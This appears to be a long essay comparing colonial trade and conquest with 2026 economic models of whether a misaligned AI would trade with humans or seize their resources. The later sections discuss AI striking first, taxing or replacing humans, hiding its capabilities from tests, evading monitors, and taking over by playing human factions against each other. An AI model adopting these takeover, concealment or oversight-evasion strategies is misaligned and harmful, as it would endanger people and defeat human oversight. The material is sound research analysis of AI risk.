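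The newcomers could pass the cost of fighting to someone else, and they also wanted land that the Mi'kmaq were using. Either change might have been enough to end the peace, so this is weaker evidence than Candela and Geloso suggest for their claim that the lack of a state had kept the peace.

### The West African coast

Portuguese ships reached West Africa south of the Sahara in the 1440s, and in 1482 the Portuguese built a fort at Elmina, in what is now Ghana. Dutch, English, French and Danish traders followed. For most of the next four centuries the Europeans held forts, islands and a few coastal towns. They paid rent to local rulers for many of the forts, whose heaviest guns pointed out to sea to defend against other Europeans.

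For two centuries the largest part of the trade here was the sale of human beings. European and American ships carried off about 12.5 million Africans, and nearly 2 million of them died during the crossing. Buyers and sellers were at peace with each other, and the violence fell on the captives, who had no part in the bargain. But the sellers were not always safe either. In 1526 Afonso I of Kongo, farther south, complained to the king of Portugal that traders were seizing his subjects, including nobles and his own relatives.

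StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* attributes the small size of Europe's footholds in Africa and Asia to disease and to the military and political skill of local peoples. Malaria and yellow fever killed nearly half of the British soldiers in Sierra Leone every year between 1817 and 1836, so an army could have landed there but could not have stayed long. Disease therefore protected West Africans from Europeans, while in the Americas it killed the people Europeans were displacing.

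West African states were also hard to beat in battle. Dahomey conquered the port of Whydah in 1727, and the European forts there kept trading on the Dahomean king's terms. In 1824 an Asante army defeated a British force on the Gold Coast and killed the governor who led it.

Europeans also depended on African sellers. They captured few slaves themselves because African rulers and merchants controlled the supply, and these sellers could take captives to another captain if the price was too low. A European company that attacked its suppliers would have lost business to its rivals. The sellers' leverage seems to have mattered less than disease and arms in preventing conquest, because Europeans still depended on African producers and brokers for palm oil when they conquered them in the 1880s.

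Quinine and better guns had by then made conquest much easier, and rising export prices had made the region more attractive. But disease cannot have made conquest impossible, because the Portuguese began conquering territory in Angola in 1575, long before quinine was available. They relied heavily on African allies and soldiers, and for a long time their control did not reach far inland.

### When access is cheaper than rule

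By the middle of the nineteenth century Britain could defeat most of the countries it traded with outside Europe and North America, but it annexed only some of them. *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson 1953) argues that Britain followed the same policy whether or not it annexed a country: "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". Informal control, or informal empire, here means influence over a country that keeps its own government. Britain used treaties, loans, diplomatic pressure and sometimes warships to get favourable conditions for its trade.

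Much of Britain's trade and investment lay outside its colonies. By 1880, Britons had about £1,187 million in credit abroad, no more than a sixth of it in the empire. The empire never bought much more than a third of Britain's exports in any year of the nineteenth century. In Argentina and Brazil, people who had grown rich from foreign trade usually defended it in local politics, so Britain seldom needed to intervene.

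An invented example shows why trading with a country might be worth more than ruling it. Under a treaty, the trade brings Britain 50 a year, while consuls and an occasional gunboat cost 10, leaving 40. If Britain ruled the country, trade would rise to 80, but soldiers and officials would cost 60, leaving 20, so Britain prefers the treaty. Now suppose the local government can no longer keep order, and trade under the treaty falls by half. The treaty then brings in 25 and still costs 10, leaving 15, so ruling becomes the better choice. The treaty would also be worth 15 on average if there were an even chance that a rival empire would annex the country and shut Britain out. Conquest can therefore become worthwhile even if the goods, the prices and the balance of strength stay the same.

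Gallagher and Robinson think something like this happened in Africa after 1880, when rival powers were claiming territory and Britain found few large states it could work through. British ministers first tried cheaper methods, such as recognising a rival's claim in return for free trade in that territory, or chartering companies to govern.

In Egypt, informal control helped destroy the government it relied on. Foreign loans ruined the country's finances, which Britain and France then took over to protect the lenders. This provoked a revolt, and Britain invaded in 1882 to suppress it. Britain meant to restore the Egyptian ruler and withdraw, but the invasion left him too weak to govern alone, so the troops stayed. The prime minister, William Gladstone, remarked gloomily, "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government."

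### China's treaty ports

China is the largest case of a country forced to trade but not fully annexed. Britain went to war with it in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. The peace treaty of 1842 gave Britain the island of Hong Kong and opened five ports to its traders. After a second war, China had to open more ports, legalise opium imports and, in 1860, give Kowloon to Britain.

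In these treaty ports, foreigners ran their own districts and answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts. Treaties fixed import duties, so China could not raise them to protect its industries. A foreign-run customs service collected the duties for the Chinese government. *British Informal Empire* (Dean, 1976) lists other concessions that British diplomats won without fighting, including early access to the Yangtze River and a share in China's coastal shipping. On the scale from free exchange to annexation, this was a coerced treaty whose terms the stronger side kept expanding.

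Most British merchants still did not want Britain to annex more of China. When some proposed in 1862 that Shanghai become a free port, British diplomats refused because they thought the pressure needed to get China's consent would damage trade in the long run. Officials did not want to govern a second India. Britain helped the Qing dynasty, which it had fought until 1860, defeat the Taiping rebels because disorder was bad for business. A British officer, Charles Gordon, led Chinese troops against them.

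Dean nevertheless denies that China belonged to an informal empire. He thinks the term should apply only where the stronger country subordinated the weaker one economically and profited from it. His trade figures show that Britain gained little. China supplied 13.8 per cent of Britain's imports in 1800 but 3.2 per cent in 1870, and its share of British exports was below 1 per cent as late as 1855. British investors put almost nothing into China before the 1870s. Foreign merchants also competed with each other, which let Chinese merchants bargain. Dean adds that Chinese dynasties had long given foreigners a place in government, so foreign customs officials were less novel than they seemed to Europeans.

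Dean and the historians he criticises disagree more about the term "informal empire" than about China. Attard notes in *Informal Empire* that the term has been contentious ever since Gallagher and Robinson made it popular. They themselves say that Britain's political hold in China produced few new customers. But even a failed attempt at control matters to the people who live under it, and China lost authority over its tariffs and part of its courts whether or not British merchants got rich. Dean is also unconvincing when he counts the duty on opium as a benefit that partly offset the harm, because China could have raised revenue without relying on addiction.

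His figures do help explain why Britain held back. The Chinese economy was largely self-sufficient, so a conqueror would have had less trade to expand. The British government was also already doing well from the trade. Between 1850 and 1870, almost a tenth of its revenue came from its tax on tea, nearly all of which came from China, and it raised this money without any British tax collectors there. When buyers later wanted more tea of a more consistent quality, Britain developed plantations in India instead of pressing China harder.

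China did lose other territory. Russia took a vast area in the north-east between 1858 and 1860, and Japan took Taiwan in 1895. By the end of the century several powers held leased ports and spheres of influence, so each had a reason to object if another tried to take the whole country.

### Siam between two empires

Siam, now Thailand, made its concessions before anyone attacked it. Its king, Mongkut, had watched Britain defeat China and neighbouring Burma. In 1855 he signed a treaty with John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, that limited Siam's import duties to 3 per cent, ended most of the royal trading monopolies and let British subjects answer to their own consul. Other countries soon obtained similar treaties. Rice exports grew enormously, and Britain got nearly everything it might have wanted from ruling the country.

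France was a greater danger. It was building an empire in what are now Vietnam and Cambodia, and in 1893 it sent gunboats up the river to Bangkok and made Siam give up its territory east of the Mekong. But Britain had finished conquering Burma in 1885, and neither power wanted the other on its border. In 1896 they agreed to keep their troops out of the central river basin, where most of Siam's people and wealth were. In the invented example, a promise like this restores the value of access to 40, because neither power has to worry that the other will take the territory first.

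Siam kept its independence by giving up land and authority. It ceded more territory to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909, and it did not recover full control of its tariffs and courts until the 1920s and 1930s. Meanwhile, its kings built a modern army and administration. These reforms probably helped, since a government that could keep order and honour treaties gave foreigners less reason to replace it, but they would not have stopped a determined invasion by Britain or France.

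### Were the Europeans really stronger?

According to the political scientist J. C. Sharman, most European trade in Asia and Africa before the late eighteenth century took place because Europeans could not conquer, not because they were showing restraint. He argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that European expansion was "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination".

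Sharman argues against the military revolution thesis. As Kinkel (2019) summarizes it in a review of Sharman's book, the thesis is that guns and new kinds of fortress led European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to raise larger, better-trained armies and build larger bureaucracies to manage them. Supporters of the thesis think this gave Europeans the power to conquer other continents.

Sharman objects that the armies that fought in Europe seldom went overseas. Small expeditions and chartered companies went instead and depended on local allies. His article *Myths of military revolution* concludes that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution mainly by winning local support and deferring to powerful states. In a passage quoted in InDepthNews' *Why Europe Came Out on Top*, he writes that Europeans deferred to the Asian empires because they generally realised they were unlikely to defeat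 much larger armies.

Europeans had a clear advantage at sea. Around 1700, English forces had one cannon for every 1,000 soldiers but one for every 2.4 sailors (Sharman, *Gunboat Diplomacy*). Most Asian rulers left sea trade to merchants and did not try to control it with warships, so Europeans could dominate shipping lanes without threatening what those rulers cared about most. The published version, *Power and Profit at Sea* (Sharman 2019), credits Europeans with greater technical capacity at sea and a greater inclination to use it.

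This helps explain some early conquests as well as the long periods of trade. The Dutch could destroy the Bandanese in 1621 because ships could reach every part of a few small islands. The English East India Company also relied on ships, but they could not hold an inland province, and it lost its war with the Mughals in the 1680s. Because the company had already tried war and failed, its next six decades of buying cloth in Bengal are poor evidence that a stronger power will be patient.

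Unlike Sharman, the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that constant war in Europe gave Europeans a lead in gunpowder technology. Sharman's claim is also about land warfare in general, so it may not hold in places where a small force with good guns and rich backers could win. Still, there is a strong case that before about 1750 Europeans were weak on land against the large Asian empires and in most of West Africa, where disease weakened them further.

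West Africa therefore mostly fails the test. Europeans could not have conquered much of the interior until well into the nineteenth century, so they refrained from a conquest within their power for a few decades at most. Britain burned the Asante capital, Kumasi, in 1874 and withdrew, but took over the kingdom in 1896. The Hudson's Bay Company's long trade is also a doubtful example, because its few men on the shore could not have conquered the interior.

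Acadia is a partial example of unequal trade that lasted without conquest. In 1671 there were only about 500 Acadians and probably around 3,000 Mi'kmaq. Candela and Geloso's growth rate implies about 2,000 Acadians in 1710, and by 1755 there were 16,000, nearly seven times the number of Mi'kmaq. Numbers are only a rough guide to strength, because the Mi'kmaq knew the country better and could move quickly. But the Acadians were well armed and would probably have won a war in the last few decades of this period, and they did not start one. They could drain more marsh when they needed land, so this was only a mild test of their restraint.

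China is a harder test. British and French troops entered Beijing in 1860, so Britain clearly could have taken more ports, and perhaps a province or two. Its decision not to take more of the coast therefore counts as restraint, but its failure to annex the whole country may not, because it is unclear whether Britain could have governed some 400 million people.

Siam is the clearest case of unequal trade that lasted without conquest. Britain and France each conquered neighbours of Siam that were at least as hard to subdue, and either could probably have taken Bangkok if the other had stood aside. But Siam had a government that both empires recognised and could deal with, and each preferred that government to having the other as a neighbour. Siam's rice exports did not protect it, since Britain annexed Burma, which also exported rice. The presence of a rival does not always protect a weaker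 people either. Fear of Russia led Japan to take over Hokkaido.

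## Models of trade and predation between AI and humans

Three papers from 2026 extend economists' models of settlers, bandits and kings to a misaligned AI that could trade with humans or take what it wanted. They reach different conclusions about which it would do, largely because they make different assumptions about what the AI needs. The payoffs in all three are assumed rather than based on observations of AI systems, so the results show what would follow if the assumptions were true.

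### A dilemma and a legal way out

Salib and Goldstein begin with present law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. The company may delete or retrain the system, and courts and police will enforce that right. If a system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner has good reason to switch. The system has reason to resist, since it cannot achieve its goals once the company deletes it or changes them. Each side also has reason to make its attack final, because an opponent that survives may strike back.

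They give the choice these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it keeps the peace. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had kept the peace. Only the order of the numbers matters, but that order assumes that striking first is a great advantage. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would give a milder game, and say they chose the game that is hardest to escape.

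Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, in their view, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right against deletion might help a little. If the law protected the AI from deletion but let its owner put it to work, an obedient AI might get 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI would prefer this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans would prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if the payoff from a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, the scheme would fail, because there would be too little to give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans might also withdraw the right later, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger.

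Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract not to wage war would be worthless, because the loser would have no court left to sue in, but courts could enforce smaller contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it cheated. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue, or people could get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

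Each deal is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 a side could win by attacking. But a side can attack only once, and if the deals continue, each side will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 of them.

This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed before cooperation becomes the better choice, but that is true only if the impatience is slight. If each side values the next deal at 99.9 per cent of the present one, an endless series of deals is worth 3,000 today, which is less than 5,000. With their numbers, cooperation is better only if that percentage is above 99.94. This is easy to meet if the two sides make a deal every hour but hard if they make one a month.

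The rights do not rule out war either. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking, which brings 1,000, than by offering to trade, which brings nothing. Suppose each side expects 2,000 deals, worth 6,000, and must choose now between attacking and trading throughout. A side does better by trading only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below one half. If it expects only 1,667 deals, that chance must be below about one in a thousand. The rights therefore replace a dilemma with a problem of trust, which is an improvement, but the outcome still depends heavily on what each side believes about the other.

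The model assumes that neither side knows which deal will be the last. If they knew, both would attack at that deal, which would give them reason to attack at the one before it, and so on back to the first. It also assumes that the prize for attacking stays at 5,000 however rich the two sides become, but an AI that grew stronger through trade might do better to trade first and attack later. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AIs would use their rights to gain power, but argue that the incentive to keep trading is strong enough for the rights to do more good than harm.

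Studies of trade between people support the idea that trade could help keep peace between AI and humans. In one survey of research on trade and conflict, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is the best evidence that trade itself made the difference, since countries that trade a lot may be friendly already. But it measured voting rather than conflict, and everyone in these studies belonged to a society that still needed human workers.

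Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, which might win a war against humans but could also lose one. They exclude an AI that could reliably overpower humanity, because it "may simply not need anything from humans" and would risk little by attacking. They do not think every superintelligence would be in this position. One that was better than people at everything might still hire them for work in which they had a comparative advantage. It might also buy resources from them, but only until it had what it wanted. After that, the argument holds only if human labour is still worth paying for. Salib and Goldstein think it could be for a long time, partly because robots may stay clumsy at delicate work, but they admit that it might not be.

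### Removing humanity's defences one at a time

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, works in stages toward the case of an AI too strong for any government to punish. In his model, an AI that cares nothing for human welfare wants to make paperclips, which require zinc. Humans own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it.

At first humans can punish theft, but they do so only when it costs less than putting up with the theft. Suppose a theft costs them 50, while recovering the zinc and punishing the AI costs 20. They will punish the AI, so an AI that expects this buys the zinc. If punishment would cost 80, they will tolerate the theft, so the AI steals. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

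He then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals of equal strength, and lets people move some of their production into a rival's territory. To illustrate his payoffs with invented numbers, suppose the AI gets 10 in the first year if it takes all the zinc, but only 4 in each later year because people leave. If it takes a smaller amount, they stay and it gets 7 every year. Taking everything brings 3 more in the first year and 3 less in every later year. The AI therefore does better by taking the smaller amount if it values next year's zinc at half or more of this year's. Moving helps people only if the rival takes less than the AI they are leaving, though the rival need not be kind.

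Thompson next considers a case in which people cannot leave, perhaps because the AIs collude or one is much stronger than the rest. The AI then has the encompassing interest that Olson attributed to settled rulers. People who lose everything produce less the next year, so the same numbers apply, and a patient AI takes 7 a year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AIs short-term goals, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could therefore backfire. A patient AI might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate if that led people to produce more.

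Thompson's discussion of slavery shows that this is a low standard for a good outcome. An AI that enslaved people would have the same reason to feed them, educate them and keep them healthy, as long as this increased what it could take from them.

In the last case, the AI has one chance to get the zinc and gains nothing from later production. Thompson's solution is the credit arrangement that Leeson described between caravans and villagers. People keep too little zinc to be worth stealing, and a patient enough AI pays them in advance to produce more. A less patient AI ignores them, and they live on the little they make.

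The payoffs in Thompson's model do not support his claim that humans do worse at each stage. In the model, people who sell on credit get the full gain from a trade, while people under a ruler with an encompassing interest pay tax every year and get nothing back. An AI has to pay for human output unless it has a secure claim to it, in which case it can keep taking a share.

He concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, humans cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

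Thompson also builds a fourth condition into the payoffs, which is that the AI always loses if humans stop producing. He defends this with comparative advantage, since an AI might have better uses for its processing power than making zinc. But that does not settle what happens if the AI can take the mine as well as the zinc. Suppose it can seize the mine and run it with machines, earning 8 a year after all costs, including the value of its processing power, while taxing human miners brings in 7. Taking everything then gives the AI 10 in the first year and 8 in every later year, which is more than taxing would bring in every year. Patience no longer gives the AI a reason to hold back, because it has no later loss to weigh against its immediate gain.

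Thompson briefly considers an AI that does not rely on humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them by accident, for example through pollution, and that they could pay it to be more careful. If the AI wanted nothing they had, though, it is unclear what they could pay with. He also assumes that an AI that did not need people would not want the resources they live on, but settlers in North America often wanted land without wanting its inhabitants' labour.

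### When exchange stops protecting humans

Mohseni (2026) makes replacement central to his argument in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. He also asks whether humans would be better off than they were before AI, which is a stricter test than survival. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal, known as its disagreement point, and a stronger AI can make that outcome worse for humans. If a conflict would leave people with half of what they had, they might accept a deal that left them with 60 per cent. Both sides would prefer the deal to a conflict, but people would have been better off if AI had never arrived.

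In his model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x. Humans need at least a share x̄ to maintain the labour, institutions and equipment that the AI relies on. If they get it, the AI produces κ from each unit of resources it holds. Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ of that. So κ is the AI's capability and θ is its independence, which ranges from 0, if it can produce nothing without humans, to 1, if it can produce just as much without them.

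Consider an AI that does not care about humans. It can take all the resources and produce κθ alone, or leave humans a share x and produce κ(1 − x) with their help. Cooperation is better for the AI only if

x < 1 − θ.

Humans have a minimum too. Mohseni writes xₕ for the share that would make them as well off as they were before AI. In his calculations, the human payoff is 1 − e⁻ˢˣ, where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, s was 1 and humans had everything. If AI raises s to 4, a quarter of the resources is worth as much to them as all of it used to be, so xₕ = 0.25. An exchange can leave both sides better off only if

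θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ).

If x̄ is 0.1, the larger of the two shares is 0.25, and θ must be below 0.75.

If θ is 0.5, the AI working alone would produce half of what it could produce with all the resources and human help. If humans take 40 per cent of the resources, it produces 60 per cent of that maximum, so both sides gain. If θ is 0.8, the AI will give up less than 20 per cent, but humans need more than 25 per cent to gain. They might still accept 15 per cent if a conflict would leave them with less, but any deal the AI would accept leaves them worse off than before.

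The AI's capability, κ, drops out of the condition because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without humans. A more capable AI is worse for humans in this model only if it also needs them less, bargains harder or has less to fear from them. Mohseni explicitly assumes that it would.

Even an AI that needs humans may not treat them well. If it had all the bargaining power, it would give them only enough to keep them working, or what they would get from a conflict if that was more. In the example, the minimum share of 0.1 gives humans a payoff of 0.33, about half the 0.63 they had before AI. An AI that could produce nothing alone might still leave them with only this much, if a conflict would leave them no better off.

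At θ = 1, every unit that humans keep is a loss to the AI, so it will share only if humans can threaten it with losses. Mohseni uses γ for the loss that humans could inflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. Humans can keep their former standard of living only if γ is greater than xₕ. In the example, they would have to be capable of destroying over a quarter of the AI's potential output.

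A fixed threat deters an AI less as the AI grows. The ability to destroy 30 units of output is enough to deter an AI that could produce 100, but it is only 3 per cent of the output of one that could produce 1,000. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy valuable resources after an AI takeover. To satisfy Mohseni's condition, the amount it could destroy would have to grow with the AI's economy, and people would have to live alongside the system.

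Comparative advantage means that humans add something to production, so θ is below 1, but what they add may be too little to meet their needs. If θ is 0.9, their help is worth at most a tenth of the resources to the AI, and in the example they need a quarter. Competition between AIs, which protects people in one of Thompson's cases, does not remove this limit. Rival AIs would bid for human help until the winner gained nothing from it, which would raise the human share to at most 1 − θ.

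Competition among humans weakens their bargaining position. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, each has a reason to undercut the others until it gets no more than it would without a deal, however much the AI depends on the supply. Salib and Goldstein's plan allows this competition because AIs could make contracts with anyone willing. Their claim that contracts would keep the peace could still be right, but most people might gain very little from those contracts. A small group that controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere, such as chips, would do much better.

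The most hopeful objection is that AI could make people so productive that they would need very little. Mohseni agrees that this would help. If s were 20 instead of 4, xₕ would fall to 0.05, and θ could be as high as 0.9 before exchange failed. The limit would then come from x̄. But once the AI needed no human help, it would get nothing in return for giving people even 5 per cent of the resources.

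An AI might make that gift if it cared about people. Mohseni measures care by the weight α, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on the human payoff. With θ = 1 and xₕ = 0.25, α must be above 0.28 if κ is 1 and above 0.97 if κ is 100. These figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The required weight rises towards 1 as κ grows whatever the units, but only if the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it as it grows more capable. If that value levelled off, the AI could leave people well off while caring about them much less.

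### Why the transition could bring a fight

According to Mohseni, Goldstein argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* that commitment problems and information failures are unusually likely between humans and AI. Mohseni's own model gives an example of each.

The commitment problem arises because humans may be able to stop AI development now but not later. Suppose the present arrangement is worth 0.7 to humans, and they expect only 0.4 once the AI is independent. They will stop development, even if continuing would produce enough to give them 0.75 and leave the AI better off too, because they cannot rely on an independent AI to give them that share.

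A moderately caring AI can make this problem worse. Mohseni worked through an example with many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. Humans stopped development at a loss to both sides in 65 per cent of the combinations when the AI gave their welfare no weight, and in 86 per cent when it gave their welfare a weight of 0.8. The more caring AI had given them a better deal at the start, so they had more to lose. In the cases he tried, this loss disappeared once the weight reached 0.998. The percentages depend on the starting values, but the example is a good reason not to assume that a little more alignment always makes cooperation easier.

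Humans also need to know when to stop. If they would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI has a reason to seem weaker, including one that cares about humans. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, and tests catch 30 per cent of the AIs that hide their ability. The expected benefit of hiding is then 7, so an AI that cares nothing for humans will hide if the drawbacks amount to less than that. An AI that cares about humans has at least as much reason to hide. When both kinds hide, an AI caught hiding is no more likely to be misaligned than one that was not caught.

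AI systems may also stop caring about humans as they copy and modify themselves or one another. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 25 per cent of the resources, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 40 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 20 per cent, which is less than aligned AIs give up, so the misaligned ones spread. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection also gets worse as misaligned AIs become more common.

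*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how competition could favour helpful AIs instead. AI systems that share the same technology may fail together, and humans may first repair the ones that have helped them, so helping people acts as insurance. This works only if AIs need humans to repair them and people can tell which ones have helped. Telling them apart takes effort, and people who leave that work to others still share the benefits, so the effort may not last. Even if some helpful behaviour persists, there may be too little of it for humans to survive.

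### Where the three arguments disagree

The three main papers disagree partly because they use different standards. If an AI has θ = 0.8 and humans need a quarter of the resources to live as well as before, the AI still gains from human help. On Salib and Goldstein's account, it therefore has a reason to keep the peace if trade will last long enough. On Thompson's account, a patient AI would leave people enough to keep producing. Mohseni could accept both predictions and still count the result as a failure, because people would be worse off than before AI.

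Salib and Goldstein want to prevent humanity's permanent disempowerment as well as its destruction. By that standard, life under an AI that taxes humans would already be a defeat, though Thompson offers it as a reason for optimism.

The papers also differ on whether AI could replace humans. Thompson's main cases assume that human output stays valuable to the AI. Salib and Goldstein think it may stay valuable long after AI surpasses people at every task. Mohseni assumes that AI needs humans less as it grows more capable, but he allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, so AI may never stop needing them. None of the models can settle this question. Mohseni suggests monitoring how much of what AI systems need, such as labour, chips and power, still requires people.

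If AI replaced humans completely, Salib and Goldstein would agree with Mohseni that trade could not protect them for long. Thompson would still be hopeful, because he thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal. Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything they had. How much it would want remains in dispute. An AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible, like the one in Thompson's example, would presumably want the land, energy and metal that people were using, whether or not it needed the people.

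## Arguments over whether the colonial cases apply to AI

Essayists and online commenters who draw on colonial history more directly than the models do also disagree about how long AI would need people. Their conclusions depend a good deal on which episode they have in mind.

### Could an AI simply buy what it wants?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that even a powerful AI with goals of its own would have little reason to use violence. If AIs could own property and sell their work, a very capable one would earn high wages, and if it wanted paperclips, it could buy them. An attempt to seize power might fail, and each ally the AI recruited would make discovery more likely. People could live on the capital they already own.

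Barnett also argues that AIs have a selfish reason to leave that capital alone. Each AI will become obsolete when better ones arrive, so if AIs let the strong rob the obsolete, stronger AIs could later rob them in turn. He compares them to young people, who will grow old themselves and who leave old people's savings alone even though they could easily overpower their owners.

One commenter replied that Europeans in the sixteenth-century Americas already had the cheap, lawful option that Barnett describes. They could have bought large tracts of land for small quantities of manufactured goods, but they often conquered it instead. The commenter conceded that bargaining may have been harder then than it would be with an AI that speaks human languages.

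The reply is right that a cheap purchase does not rule out conquest, but it leaves out how much land was bought. The United States bought much of the eastern half of the country through treaties, at prices that were low partly because the sellers feared what would happen if they refused. This raises a different problem for Barnett, because an AI could pay for everything it took and people could still lose nearly all they had if it was strong enough to set the price.

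His comparison with old people also assumes that AIs would extend the rule's protection to humans. American settlers cared a great deal about secure land titles, but their courts enforced settlers' titles while refusing to let Native nations choose who could buy their land. Settlers had a reason to protect the old because they expected to grow old themselves, but they didn't expect to become Cherokee. AIs that feared becoming obsolete could likewise protect older AIs without protecting humans.

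### Replacing the trading partner

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, two writers on AI risk, point out that an AI could remove people and put a better trading partner in their place, as the Dutch did with the nutmeg growers of Banda. The AI might then stop trading with people without giving up trade altogether.

They use an example from the economist Gregory Clark to show that comparative advantage guarantees workers something to sell, but not enough income to live on. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, but engines replaced so many that fewer than two million were left by 1924. There was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have covered the cost of their feed.

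Suppose a piece of land can support people whose work is worth 10 a year to an AI, or machines whose work is worth 30. If removing the people and building the machines costs the AI 100, the extra 20 a year covers that cost in five years. If the people can resist well enough to raise the cost to 1,000, it takes fifty years. Replacement therefore depends on how well people can defend themselves as well as on how useful they are.

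Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an AI could ruin people without breaking any property law, by selling them addictive goods or talking them into one bad trade after another. In 1803, Jefferson similarly expected that debts to traders would make Native leaders give up land.

The best answer to the example of the horses is that horses owned no land, while people own all the land and computers that an AI would need. People could therefore collect rent even if their labour were worthless, provided somebody could make the AI pay it.

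### Why nobody trades with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) argues that the usual explanation, that ants have nothing worth buying, is wrong. Ants could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops and carry glue into cracks. She estimates that a colony of a million would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. Nobody can take this work by force, since attacking the ants would only kill them.

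Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or make them an offer, and ants may be unable to remember a bargain. Even a simple deal, in which the ants leave a house in return for a plate of honey, would be better for both sides than poison. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

Grace's argument is strong against the analogy but weaker as a reason to expect trade to last. The peoples in the colonial cases could all talk to their conquerors, and many negotiated long, detailed treaties. The honey deal is also uncomfortably similar to what the United States offered the Cherokee, which was payment for leaving land that other people wanted. Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, while AI may eventually do everything people can. She expects that people would remain useful for some niche tasks for a while,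 and that AI could become very powerful before that ended.

### The conquistadors

People also disagree about how strong an AI would have to be to take over. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an AI Impacts essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, responds to people who thought an AI could do so only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and in 1521 he captured the capital of the Aztec empire, a state of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks these men had somewhat better weapons than their opponents and were better at diplomacy, including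 knowing when they could get away with breaking a promise.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. Each victory brings in allies for the next fight. He estimates that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. An AI could win in a similar way by advising one group of people against another, until the group it advised was following its orders.

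Barnett objected that disease explains the American conquests much better than cunning does. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off a civil war. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that Cortés had already seized the Aztec emperor and won over the Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, before smallpox struck. Even if nine-tenths of the population had died, he added, the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered. Barnett thought this ignored the collapse of the chain of command, which left an empire in an epidemic weaker than a healthy one of the same size.

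Kokotajlo suggested testing this by looking at whether small bands of outsiders had taken over European states during the Black Death. He guessed that they had not, but he hadn't checked. He added a caveat about times of chaos to the essay, then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

Another commenter on the AI Impacts essay quoted a military historian who puts Native American armies thousands of years behind European and Asian ones in military technology. If so, the conquistadors' lead was large, and their success is weak evidence about what an AI with a small lead could do. Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor, but noted in his talk that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped them out several times.

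The native allies are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo. In the discussion after the talk, one participant pointed out that Mexico held many hostile peoples who were looking for allies against one another and against the strongest local power. The Spaniards then left most local rulers in place for years and collected tribute through them. Since the army was 98 per cent native, the conquest looks more like a Mexican war from which the Spaniards gained the most than a tiny force beating an empire. That weakens the claim about how much 500 men can do, but it strengthens Kokotajlo's point about divisions, since the allies did most of the fighting and the Spaniards still ended up in charge.

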